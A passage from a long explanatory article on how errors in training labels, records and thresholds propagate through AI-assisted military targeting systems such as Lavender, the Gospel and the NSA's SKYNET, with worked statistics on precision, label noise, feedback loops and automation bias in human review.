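Civil defence workers fight fires and rescue people from collapsed buildings. One of them might call colleagues at odd hours, travel towards places that have just been bombed and share a group chat with other ministry employees. If the developers label that worker a Hamas operative, the algorithm may treat this pattern as evidence of membership and give higher scores to other rescue workers whom nobody has labelled. The source made the same point about communication patterns, saying that even someone who thought the ministry's employees deserved to be killed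 should expect the system to pick out more civilians by mistake.

Officers said Lavender sometimes flagged police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who had the same name and nickname as a militant. This fits the account of the training data but does not prove it, since a system trained on carefully chosen examples could also confuse rescue crews with fighters if the two groups used their phones in similar ways. The source did not say how many ministry employees were in the training set, and a few dozen among thousands of real fighters might have made little difference.

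There was also disagreement about who counted as a member. Another source asked whether the term covered someone who helped Hamas without a salary, or someone who had left it. An analyst can note doubt about such a case, but a training label is normally a yes or a no. Human Rights Watch points out that Israeli military law in the occupied West Bank bans organisations on broad grounds, and that the army has banned Palestinian human rights groups as terrorist. It warns that Lavender's results would be biased in the same direction if developers used similarly broad definitions, but does not claim that they did.

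### Phones that changed hands

B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened because Hamas members gave their phones to other people, such as a son, an older brother or "just a random man". He said the army would then bomb that person at home with his family.

This error occurred because the military had linked a phone number to a person, the phone passed to someone else, and nobody updated the link. It had little to do with the training examples. It is much like the Minab error, except that a phone can change hands in a minute, and satellite images can't reveal the change as they can a new wall or sports field. Another source said that people in Gaza changed phones "all the time" during the war, and that no automatic method could reliably determine whose number was whose.

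### The threshold

The threshold is not public, and the officers said it changed. B. described constant pressure to produce more targets and said that on days without enough of them, "we attacked at a lower threshold". A man who scored just below the threshold one day could therefore become a potential target the next, even if the army had learned nothing new about him.

Four of the six sources said that Lavender had at one stage listed as many as 37,000 people. B. said the total depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When officers set it low, he said, the system began to mark civil defence workers and police, and he objected partly because he thought they were not worth the bombs.

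Ben Daniel (2026) writes in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion article in +972 Magazine, that the demand for targets came from the top of the government. According to an Israeli newspaper account cited in the article, the chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes at a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The prime minister asked why there had not been 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November, the army said it had struck 15,000 targets. These figures include targets of every kind, including buildings, so they show how strong the demand was but not how much of it Lavender met.

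### The sample check

According to the officers, Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected. They concluded that it had correctly identified Hamas affiliation in 90 percent of cases. The Guardian reports that Unit 8200, which had developed Lavender, carried out the check itself. After the check, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the system had selected someone.

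The meaning of "90 percent accurate" for a list of tens of thousands depends on how the checkers defined the labels, as well as on several other numbers. "Affiliation with Hamas" is broader than membership of its military wing. If the checkers counted a ministry employee as affiliated, as the training team reportedly had, they would have recorded a civilian as a correct result. Such a check can find only people who do not meet the army's definition, even if the definition itself is faulty. Neither report explains what standard the checkers used, what evidence they had, or whether anyone repeated the check after the threshold changed.

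### Twenty seconds

The sources said that before a suspected junior militant's home was bombed, officers had to check only that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, often listening to the voice on the phone, and went through dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

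B. said officers had earlier made more thorough checks but dropped them once the system seemed to be right most of the time. The remaining check could catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife but not one given to his son or brother, and it could not distinguish a male rescue worker from a male fighter. More time would have helped only if officers had also looked at evidence other than the score.

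Some of the officers defended the procedure. One argued that an analyst's time was worth spending on senior commanders but not on junior militants, and accepted that the army would sometimes attack the wrong person as a result. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Since not all of Abraham's sources opposed the software, they are less likely to have exaggerated how much the army relied on it.

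### From a name to a house

To locate the people Lavender had listed, officers copied their names into tracking programs, one of which was called "Where's Daddy?". The programs followed thousands of people at once and sent an alert when one of them entered the family home, which an officer then marked for bombing. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had fallen.

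Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military used a tool with this function, but could not confirm its other technical details. It also concluded that phone location data is not accurate enough to establish that a particular person is in a particular place. Tracking could not correct a mistake about who had the phone. If a militant's brother carried the phone home, the system would show the militant as being home.

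A wrong name on the tracking list put everyone in that person's house at risk. The sources said that the army usually attacked junior targets with unguided bombs, which could bring down the whole building. Two of them said that officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war, though B. said that the limit later dropped to five before rising again. Estimates of how many civilians were present may also have contained errors from the data behind them. In data that the military had apparently published online by accident, Human Rights Watch found population figures for districts of Gaza that matched a ten-year-old census, but it could not establish for certain how the military used them.

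Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’* that "in many cases" the military struck a house when the intended target was not inside, because officers had not checked again just before the strike. *‘NAZA’* introduces their documentary of the same name, for which they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, all anonymous. Abraham had already used some of these interviews in earlier articles, so the film adds testimony but is not a fully independent check on those articles. Israeli officials condemned the film when almost nobody had seen it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* (2026).

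### The Gospel

Lavender marked people, while another system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), recommended buildings and other structures. Media reports summarised by Human Rights Watch divide the Gospel's targets into military sites, underground sites such as tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Power targets are civilian structures that the army attacked to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas, according to current and former intelligence analysts. The Conversation cites a +972 report that the Gospel produced targets "almost automatically". Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably also used positive-unlabelled learning, but much less is known about it than about Lavender. A family home could become a target because of a label on someone who lived there, so a mistaken label could also lead to the home being wrongly targeted.

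### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects most of this account. It said in a statement to the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and produce up-to-date information on the military members of terrorist organisations. The IDF said Lavender was not a list of confirmed members whom the army could attack, and denied using any AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is one. It said information systems were only tools for analysts, who had to verify independently that each target met the definitions in international law and the IDF's own stricter directives.

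The IDF also said that its procedures required a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, and that it did not strike when the harm would be excessive. It said that commanders judged this on the information they had before the strike. It also said that the law allowed attacks on identified members of an organised armed group, and that Israeli policy on this had not changed during the war. According to the IDF, Hamas placed its fighters and equipment among civilians, including in homes, hospitals and schools. The IDF said that it examined exceptional incidents thoroughly, chose munitions to limit civilian harm and used guided ones in a clear majority of strikes. It described unguided bombs as standard weapons that its pilots could drop with high precision. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people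 in their homes.

In its response published by the Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF called some of the claims "baseless in fact" and said others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and the law. It also denied to +972 Magazine that a kill list existed. A military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the software again on 7 April, according to UPI (2024).

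Part of this reply is compatible with the officers' accounts, since the IDF's directives could require an independent examination of every target while staff spent 20 seconds on each. But the denial that any system predicts whether someone is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which a senior officer said that the tool rated people by their similarity to known militants and that his team then set a threshold. In November 2023 the IDF had also acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The IDF could answer that the lecture described an earlier tool, or that a score is not an identification until an analyst accepts it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims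 without access to the IDF's systems.

### How well supported each claim is

The claims about Lavender do not all have the same support. B. is the source for several of the most quoted ones.

| Reported claim | Unnamed sources | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| The system scored people by likeness to known militants | Several of the officers | The 2023 lecture and its slides; the 2021 book describes a similar machine |
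| Ministry and civil defence staff were in the training data | One, who worked with the training team | None public |
| Up to 37,000 people marked | Four of the six | None public |
| Officers lowered the threshold when targets ran short | B. | The lecture confirms that staff set a threshold |
| A sample check found 90 percent accuracy | "The sources", without a number | None public |
| About 20 seconds on each name | B. | None public |
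| Passed-on phones caused most mistakes | B.; another source said phones often changed hands | None public |
| A program tracked targets to their homes | Several of the officers | Human Rights Watch confirmed a tool with this function |

The officers also disagree about timing. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. But the sources said approval to adopt Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war, and another source said staff added everyone Lavender had marked to the tracking programs a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. If E. is right, the bombing of junior militants was ending just as Lavender's lists came into general use, and far fewer strikes would have depended on them. E. may have known only one unit's work. The sources agreed that by April 2024 the army was no longer mass-producing junior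 targets.

### What has emerged since

In August 2025 the same three outlets reported on the Israeli Military Intelligence Directorate's classified database of fighters. According to *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* (Abraham, 2025), it contained the names of 47,653 people whom the directorate considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 it listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, about 8,900 in total. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 dead by then. The army confirmed that the database existed, and intelligence sources told the reporters that the army regarded it as the only authoritative count.

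These figures contradict Israel's public claims. Officials had generally said that one or two civilians died for every militant, which would have meant roughly 17,700 to 26,500 dead fighters. Arab News' *Gaza civilian death toll could be as high as 83%* (2025) quotes a retired Israeli general who saw "absolutely no connection" between the announced numbers and reality. In January 2026 Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a total of about 70,000 dead. Ben Daniel writes that the deputy chief of staff described them all as terrorists, although the directorate's whole list, living and dead, had far fewer names.

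The 83 percent figure does not measure Lavender's errors, however. It counts everyone as a civilian unless the database names them as a dead fighter, so the civilian count would include fighters whose deaths Israeli intelligence missed and members of smaller armed groups. It also covers the whole war and every kind of attack. Most importantly, a strike can kill many civilians even when the label is right. If the army correctly identifies a fighter and bombs his home, killing him and five relatives, 83 percent of the dead are civilians.

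Later data makes it still harder to attribute the share of civilians among the dead to Lavender. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports figures from the conflict monitor ACLED for the offensive that began in March 2025, about a year after the sources said the mass targeting of junior militants had stopped. Unless the army resumed that targeting, something else accounts for most of the civilian deaths in the offensive.

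The length of Lavender's list is not evidence that thousands of the names were wrong. The Guardian noted that Lavender had marked 37,000 people, while US and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at about 25,000 to 30,000. But Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad, and the directorate later counted 34,973 Hamas operatives and 12,702 from Islamic Jihad.

Comparing names would be a better test. Sources told Abraham that the directorate had compiled its list from the armed groups' internal documents, which the army had acquired. If so, the army could check how many of the people it struck because of Lavender appear in those documents. The reporters could not make this comparison because they obtained only totals, without names, and could not verify the documents. The army has not published such a comparison.

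### A stored record and a training example

At Minab the wrong label was a stored record of one building, which an analyst could have checked and corrected. Phones passed on to other people in Gaza caused a similar problem, because a record that had once been right no longer was. The labels given to civil defence workers in the training data could cause errors even for people whose own records were accurate. If Lavender gave a high score to a rescue worker who was not among the training examples, his file might contain only accurate records of his calls and movements. The mistake would be in the labels of other people, whom the officer reviewing his name had no reason to look up. To correct it, developers would have to remove those examples, retrain the system and score the population again. Officers would also have to delete the names they had already copied into the tracking programs.

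## How can a ranking system multiply an error in its inputs?

A system inherits an error when one wrong record leads to one wrong recommendation. It amplifies the error when the record leads to several wrong recommendations, or when processing makes a doubtful record look better supported than it was. Correcting the record usually removes an inherited error, but an amplified error can remain after the correction, as with the rescue worker whom Lavender might flag because of labels given to other people.

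On the public evidence, the error behind the Minab school strike seems to have been mostly inherited. The database listed the building as a military facility, Maven reportedly recommended it, and the wrong label did not spread to other buildings. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, nonetheless use the strike to argue that AI amplifies existing failures. They accept that AI "did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence", but are concerned that the software quickly turned it into a decision and left people fewer chances to check it. This is amplification in a looser sense, because the number of wrong entries stays the same but each is more likely to lead to a strike. If hurried reviewers catch half of the wrong entries instead of nine in ten, five times as many get through.

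### How many of the flagged people are members?

Screening a large population produces false positives even when every training label is correct. Their share depends on the base rate *b* (the share of members in the population), the detection rate *r* (the share of members whom the system flags) and the false-positive rate *f* (the share of non-members whom it flags). Precision, the share of flagged people who really are members, is:

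precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

In an invented population of 500,000 people, 30,000 belong to an armed group, a base rate of 6 percent. The system flags 80 percent of the members and 2 percent of everyone else, which produces a list of 24,000 members and 9,400 civilians. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are members, is 72 percent, so more than a quarter of the people on the list are civilians. Yet its overall accuracy, the share of all 500,000 people it classifies correctly, is 97 percent, because it correctly leaves 460,600 non-members unflagged. A program that flagged nobody would have an accuracy of 94 percent, because that is the share of the population outside the group.

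Now suppose the population has only 3,000 members. The same software, with the same detection and false-positive rates, flags 2,400 members and 9,940 others, so its precision drops to 19 percent.

The effect is stronger when the thing sought is very rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), on finding rule-breaking posts online, describes a rule that 0.1 percent of content breaks. A labeller that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless content will be wrong in about half of its detections. In an older example, from *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, Schneier imagines 1,000 terrorists among 300 million Americans and a surveillance system that identifies 40 percent of them. For half of its flags to be right, the system could wrongly flag no more than 400 people, or about one in 750,000.

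### What wrong training labels add

Suppose 20,000 of the non-members in the invented population are civil servants, and developers label some of them as members, as one of Abraham's sources said the Lavender team had done with ministry staff. The model learns that working and communicating like a civil servant is a sign of membership. It now flags 8,000 of the 20,000 civil servants and still flags 2 percent of the other 450,000 non-members.

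| | Correct training labels | Some civil servants labelled as members |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Civil servants flagged | 400 | 8,000 |
| Other non-members flagged | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Total flagged | 33,400 | 41,000 |
| True precision | 72% | 59% |
| Precision in an audit that counts civil servants as members | 73% | 78% |

If the developers had mislabelled 200 civil servants, each wrong label would have led to 38 additional false positives. The numbers are invented, so the exact ratio means little, but an error that was only inherited would add at most one false positive per wrong label.

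The last row may show the more serious problem. An auditor who uses the developers' definition counts the 8,000 civil servants as correct results and gives the second model a score of 78 percent. The first model scores 73 percent on the same measure, so a team choosing between them by audit score would pick the second, which flags 7,600 more civilians.

Researchers know this problem from other fields, where people train models on a stand-in for what they want to predict. In criminal justice the stand-in is often arrest. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) explains that living in a heavily policed neighbourhood makes a person more likely to be arrested again, so a model that uses the neighbourhood can predict arrests correctly and still be wrong about who will commit crimes. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) makes a related point about audits, with the example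 of a firm that trains a hiring model on performance reviews. If the reviews are unfair to some groups, the model can pass a fairness test that relies on the same reviews, because the test has inherited their bias.

### When models tolerate wrong labels

Wrong labels do not always do this much damage. About 5 percent of the labels in real datasets are wrong, according to research cited in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026), and many models trained on such data work well.

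The best-known demonstration that neural networks can learn despite many random labelling errors is *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017). The researchers added up to 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one in a standard set of handwritten digits. Their best network still recognised more than 90 percent of the digits in a clean test set. With ten random labels for each correct one, a network reached 85 percent accuracy on a harder set of small photographs. Random errors are spread across the possible labels and roughly cancel out, which leaves the weak but consistent signal from the correct labels.

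This tolerance depends on the correct label remaining the most common one for each kind of image, if only by a small margin. It also requires enough correct examples, and the number needed rises with the noise. With ten random labels for each correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correct examples to reach 90 percent accuracy on the digits, and with 50 it needed about 10,000. Rolnick and colleagues also assumed that nobody was choosing the errors to deceive the model. The mathematical guarantee in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) is narrower. It covers only errors that fall on all classes alike, and leaves open what happens when they depend on the class or the individual example.

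The mislabelled civil servants share working hours, contacts and places of work, so their wrong labels, unlike random errors, all push the model in the same direction. Newer research has tested errors with some structure. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a study of a text classifier, estimates that mislabelling 3.5 percent of the examples at random lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while swapping the same share of labels for ones easily confused with them lowers it by 1.3 points. But in Rolnick and colleagues' tests on digits, errors that favoured easily confused classes did slightly less harm than errors that favoured arbitrary ones. The extra harm from structured errors therefore seems to vary with the task, and even a 1.3-point loss is small.

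Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) found much larger losses in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*. They blurred or otherwise degraded photographs and had a group of classifiers label them. A wrong label therefore usually matched what the degraded picture looked like, as when a bird that resembled a frog was labelled a frog. At an error rate of about 48 percent, a training method designed to cope with wrong labels reached 66 percent accuracy when the errors came from poor labellers, but only 43 to 45 percent when they came from degraded pictures. The accuracy of ordinary training fell only from 63 percent to about 60. At error rates of 10 to 20 percent, the source of the errors made little difference.

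The specialised method did badly because it treats examples that are hard to learn as probable mistakes and drops them. Errors that follow a pattern are easy to learn, so the method kept many of them. In one version of the data, "frog" became a catch-all label, and only 24 percent of the pictures labelled "frog" showed one. A cleaning program for target data could fail the same way, discarding an unusual but genuine fighter and keeping a large group of mislabelled rescue workers who resemble each other.

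These experiments also had advantages that a military in wartime lacks. The researchers knew the true label of every picture and could measure accuracy against it. They tested their models on the same kind of pictures they had trained them on, whereas a war changes how people travel and use their phones. Fighters may also copy civilian behaviour to mislead the model, so it is not safe to assume that nobody is trying to do so.

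### What "90 percent accurate" leaves open

Unit 8200's reported figure of 90 percent came from a sample of people whom Lavender had already marked, so it estimates precision, the share of marked people who were marked correctly. If that rate held for all 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked at one stage, 3,700 of them would have been marked by mistake.

"90 percent accurate" could just as easily describe a system that flags 90 percent of members and 10 percent of everyone else. In the invented population, that system flags 27,000 members and 47,000 others, so its precision is 36 percent.

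The reported figure is arithmetically possible. If 33,300 of the 37,000 were members, and the total membership was close to the 47,653 names that Israeli military intelligence later had in its database, Lavender found about 70 percent of the members and wrongly marked about one in 600 of Gaza's other residents. That false-positive rate is low, but most residents were children or women, whom a program could easily have excluded. The figures come from different dates, so this is only a rough check.

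What counted as a correct result is more uncertain than the arithmetic. +972 Magazine described the sample check as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but Common Dreams quotes another passage from the same investigation, which says the people wrongly marked "were not members of the Hamas military wing at all". By the second standard, marking a ministry clerk would count as a mistake. An excerpt in Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) puts the word "errors" in quotation marks and says that Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups. It does not make clear whether the checkers would have counted those people among the 10 percent.

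In the hypothetical audit, civil servants made up a quarter of the results counted as correct. If the same were true of Lavender, its 90 percent accuracy rate would fall to about 68 percent. Nobody has published evidence of what Lavender's actual share is.

Random sampling error adds a smaller uncertainty. If the sample contained 300 people, the margin of error would be just over three percentage points, which puts the number of mistakes between about 2,400 and 5,000.

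A precision estimate from a sample also applies only to the threshold in use when the sample was drawn. Suppose officers in the invented case lower the threshold until the system flags 90 percent of members and 5 percent of everyone else. The list gains 3,000 members and 14,100 others. Precision over the whole list drops from 72 to 53 percent, and only 18 percent of the added names are members. An officer who still quotes the old figure is applying it to people the sample never covered. RUSI warned that a low enough threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

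### Lost doubts and repeated sources

Software can also make a record look more certain than it is without adding any false statement. In the invented harbour compound, where one barracks has become a clinic, suppose an analyst wrote "probably a barracks" in 2014 on the basis of a single photograph. A program later copies the entry into a shared system that has a field for building type but none for doubt, so "probably" disappears. If the program also stamps the entry with the transfer date, the 2014 observation looks recent. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that platforms which combine many models and sources behind one interface make it hard for users to examine the data's origin and quality.

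Unreported doubts compound when a strike depends on several conclusions. To strike a person at home, a force may need to establish correctly that a phone belongs to a certain man, that he is a member of the armed group, and that he is in the house. If each conclusion has a 90 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, all three will be right only 73 percent of the time. An officer whose screen shows only a name and an address cannot see how uncertain the combined result is.

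Repetition can also multiply an error. Suppose an officer thinks the harbour building is equally likely to be a barracks or something else. He then receives a report that it is a barracks, and such a report is four times as likely if the building is a barracks as if it is not. The odds are now four to one, a probability of 80 percent. Two more reports of the same quality, from people who looked at the building separately, would each multiply the odds by four and raise the probability to 98 percent. But if all three reports copy the same 2014 entry, the probability is still 80 percent. A ranking program that counts supporting reports without tracing them to their origin would treat the copies as confirmation.

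### A check that reads the same record

The same reasoning applies to checks on a target list. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 entries are wrong. A checker who catches 90 percent of the errors by using separate evidence, such as new images or a school's website, will leave two. If the checker only compares each recommendation with the database entry behind it, all 20 will remain, because the recommendation and the entry agree. Adding more checkers who read the same entry will not catch them.

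Most real checks probably fall between these cases. If half of the wrong entries also look right in the checker's own evidence, perhaps because the images are as old as the record, the checker misses those ten and one of the other ten, and 11 errors remain. A catch rate such as 90 percent is therefore not enough to predict how many errors remain. That number also depends on whether the checker's evidence tends to be wrong about the same entries as the list.

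People who never see each other's answers can still make the same mistakes. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), which reports a field experiment with data labellers, describes how those who rarely see a positive case lean towards "no" and those who see many lean towards "yes". If all the labellers work through a similar mix of cases, their errors will be in the same direction, so a majority vote does not cancel them.

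### SKYNET

Several of these problems appear together in NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of leaked slides about a US National Security Agency program to find al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. The Intercept published them in 2015. The agency started with the phones of known couriers and screened about 55 million phones for others that "behave similarly", using 80 features of how people called and travelled.

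The program had seven known couriers to learn from. To test the method, analysts hid one courier's phone at a time, trained the program on the other six and 100,000 randomly chosen phones, and checked whether it could find the hidden one. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier, which adds little error because couriers are so rare. When they set the program to miss half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the other phones. With only seven cases, finding or missing one more courier changes the detection rate by 14 percentage points.

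The analysts then looked for more training examples. They searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers from those reports and kept the ones with "interesting" travel patterns. The false-positive rate fell to 0.008 percent. The extra examples may have improved the program, but some of the improvement may have come from how they were chosen. The program measures travel, so examples chosen for their travel patterns are easier for it to recognise. A number can also appear in a report about couriers without belonging to one.

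Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) converted these percentages into numbers of people. Among 55 million people, an error rate of 0.18 percent would wrongly flag 99,000, and a rate of 0.008 percent would wrongly flag 4,400. The program's precision, meaning the share of flagged people who were couriers, depends on how many couriers there were, which the slides do not give. If there were 1,000 and the program found half of them, precision would be about 10 percent at the lower error rate and 0.5 percent at the higher one.

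These totals assume that the agency treated every phone above the threshold as suspicious. The slides put more weight on the 500 phones with the highest scores. The agency was already monitoring 21 of these, which the slides call "tasked", while a random 500 would have contained fewer than one on average. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". The overlap does show that the program was finding something other than noise. But the agency had chosen the tasked phones because of its own earlier suspicions, so the overlap shows that the program's results matched those suspicions, but not whether either was right. It also provides little information about the other 479 phones. The slides don't make clear whether any of the 21 had been among the training examples.

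The phone with the highest score among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide lists him as both a member of al-Qaeda and an employee of Al Jazeera. Nextgov pointed out that he often travelled to conflict areas to report. A journalist who meets militants may have travel and calling patterns similar to a courier's, and the program had no information on what was said in the calls.

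Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group and the program's best-known critic, said in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* that the algorithm was good, but the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* likewise reported that the program had too little data to learn the signs of a terrorist. The slides largely support this criticism, though they also describe the results as preliminary.

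There is less support for the claim that SKYNET chose people to kill. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that such a program more likely had an advisory role. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* also describes it as unlikely that the program selected targets alone, and more probable that officers used such analysis as one source among several. Using several sources would reduce the danger from any single wrong score, but it would also introduce doubt at many points. If the score had prompted an informant's tip, officers might count the two as separate evidence.

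### Strike results fed back as proof

A system that learns from its own results can correct its errors or reinforce them. RUSI argues that militaries should feed post-strike assessments back into the models, because otherwise the same errors will repeat indefinitely. It found no sign that the IDF was doing this in Gaza, and cites +972 Magazine's report that the army had stopped assessing the damage from strikes on junior militants.

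Feedback reduces errors only if assessors can record that someone on the list was wrongly flagged. Suppose a force strikes 1,000 people picked at random from the 41,000 flagged in the second invented case. About 585 of them are members, 195 are civil servants and 220 are other civilians. If the assessors find out who each person was, they can correct 415 labels. But if they record everyone killed as a confirmed member and developers add those records to the training data, it will contain 415 more wrong labels, and the number of mislabelled civil servants will almost double, from 200 to 395. No public evidence shows that the United States or Israel has retrained a targeting model in this way, so the risk in war is inferred from other fields.

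The best-studied example is predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this process with a simple model. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, and each day the officer goes to the area matching a ball drawn at random. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Crimes in the area the officer did not visit add no balls.

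If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols is random, with odds that depend only on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start. The officer never learns that the areas are alike. If visits find a crime 11 percent of the time in B and 10 percent in A, the officer eventually goes only to B. A fair split, in proportion to the crime rates, would have sent 47.6 percent of patrols to A.

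Crimes that residents report themselves weaken the loop, because people can call the police from either area. With such reports in the data, the long-run share of patrols in A becomes:

x = (1 + k)/2 − √( ((1 + k)/2)² − sk )

Here *s* is A's share of reported crime, and *k* is the total weight of the reports divided by the weighted difference between the crime officers discover in B and in A. If reported and discovered crimes count equally in this example, *k* is 21 and A receives 46.4 percent of patrols, very close to its fair share. The error grows when the areas differ more. Under the formula, the busier of two districts in Oakland, California, receives about 60 percent of patrols, while its fair share is 56.7 percent.

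Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction to keep frequent visits from inflating the count. If officers spend 90 percent of their time in one area, the software should discard 90 percent of the crimes they discover there. In simulations, this brought the predictions close to the true rates. But the correction assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate, and the researchers acknowledged that it might fail otherwise.

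PredPol, the software at the centre of this research, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes an explanation of why that model causes no such loop for earthquakes: "you have seismographs everywhere". They record a tremor wherever it happens, whatever the model predicted.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols under PredPol and under hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers to places with many recent crimes. Both developed a bias through feedback. PredPol was on average fairer and more accurate over the period, but its bias grew faster. On the last day, a version of hot-spot policing that used a full year of data was the most accurate method in six of the eight settings. In some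 settings the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, contrary to expectations from earlier studies of other cities. A feedback loop can therefore arise without advanced software, and where it sends patrols depends on local data.

The comparison with war is limited because police can return to the same street every day, while a military force does not usually strike the same house again, and a person it has killed makes no more calls. In war, the feedback loop would more likely run through surveillance. Analysts watch a flagged person more closely, so they find more contacts and more movements that seem suspicious. His contacts then receive higher scores because they know him.

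War also has some equivalent of the residents' calls. RUSI notes that the IDF could use journalists' reports, health ministry records and its own constant surveillance to check who had died. These sources also have gaps. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá in which the software missed districts where victims seldom reported crimes, even though its data did not come from patrols. Deaths in a besieged area with no working phone network could likewise go unreported.

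### Volume

Generating targets faster produces more errors even when the share of wrong entries stays the same. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces struck about 5,000 targets in 96 hours early in recent operations, and that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. If 2 percent of entries are wrong, that would be 100 wrong targets in four days, or 20 an hour at the higher rate. According to the same reports, Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated 2,000 of the 5,000 targets. It is unclear whether Grok proposed new targets or retrieved existing entries from a database. Any errors in retrieved entries would carry over, and newly proposed targets could introduce others.

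A longer list may also contain a higher share of errors, because planners have to draw on records that analysts have neglected. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who told a Sky documentary that analysts had fully developed only a small share of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. The rules required analysts to recheck developed targets every three to five years, but in practice analysts updated them much less often. Suppose 2 percent of the best 1,000 entries are wrong and 5 percent of the next 4,000. The shorter list then contains 20 errors, and the full list, which is five times as long, contains 220.

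Faster software does not automatically make checking faster. If an analyst needs half an hour to check an entry against separate evidence, a team of 20 can check 40 entries an hour. Keeping up with 1,000 an hour would take 500 analysts.

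## Do human reviewers catch a wrong recommendation?

Hiring enough analysts to review every entry would help only if they rejected the incorrect ones. The main reason to doubt that they would is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms of it: errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert.

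One outdated entry can cause both kinds of error. In the invented harbour compound, the software recommends the third building as a barracks and the officer approves it, which is an error of commission. The officer also searches the no-strike list, finds nothing, and so never asks whether civilians use the building, which is an error of omission. The officer may feel that the record and the empty search are two checks that agreed.

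How much checking is enough depends on how reliable the system is and how much harm a mistake would do. If 98 of every 100 entries are right, an officer who accepts one without checking it will usually be right, but a 2 percent chance of bombing a clinic would still justify looking at a recent photograph. An officer who looked, found nothing odd and approved the strike may be wrong without showing automation bias. People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than their own judgement, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

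### Volunteers

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission in which a robot advised participants. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. The robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had set the robot to disagree half of the time, regardless of who was right. Each participant did this 12 times and never learned which answers were correct.

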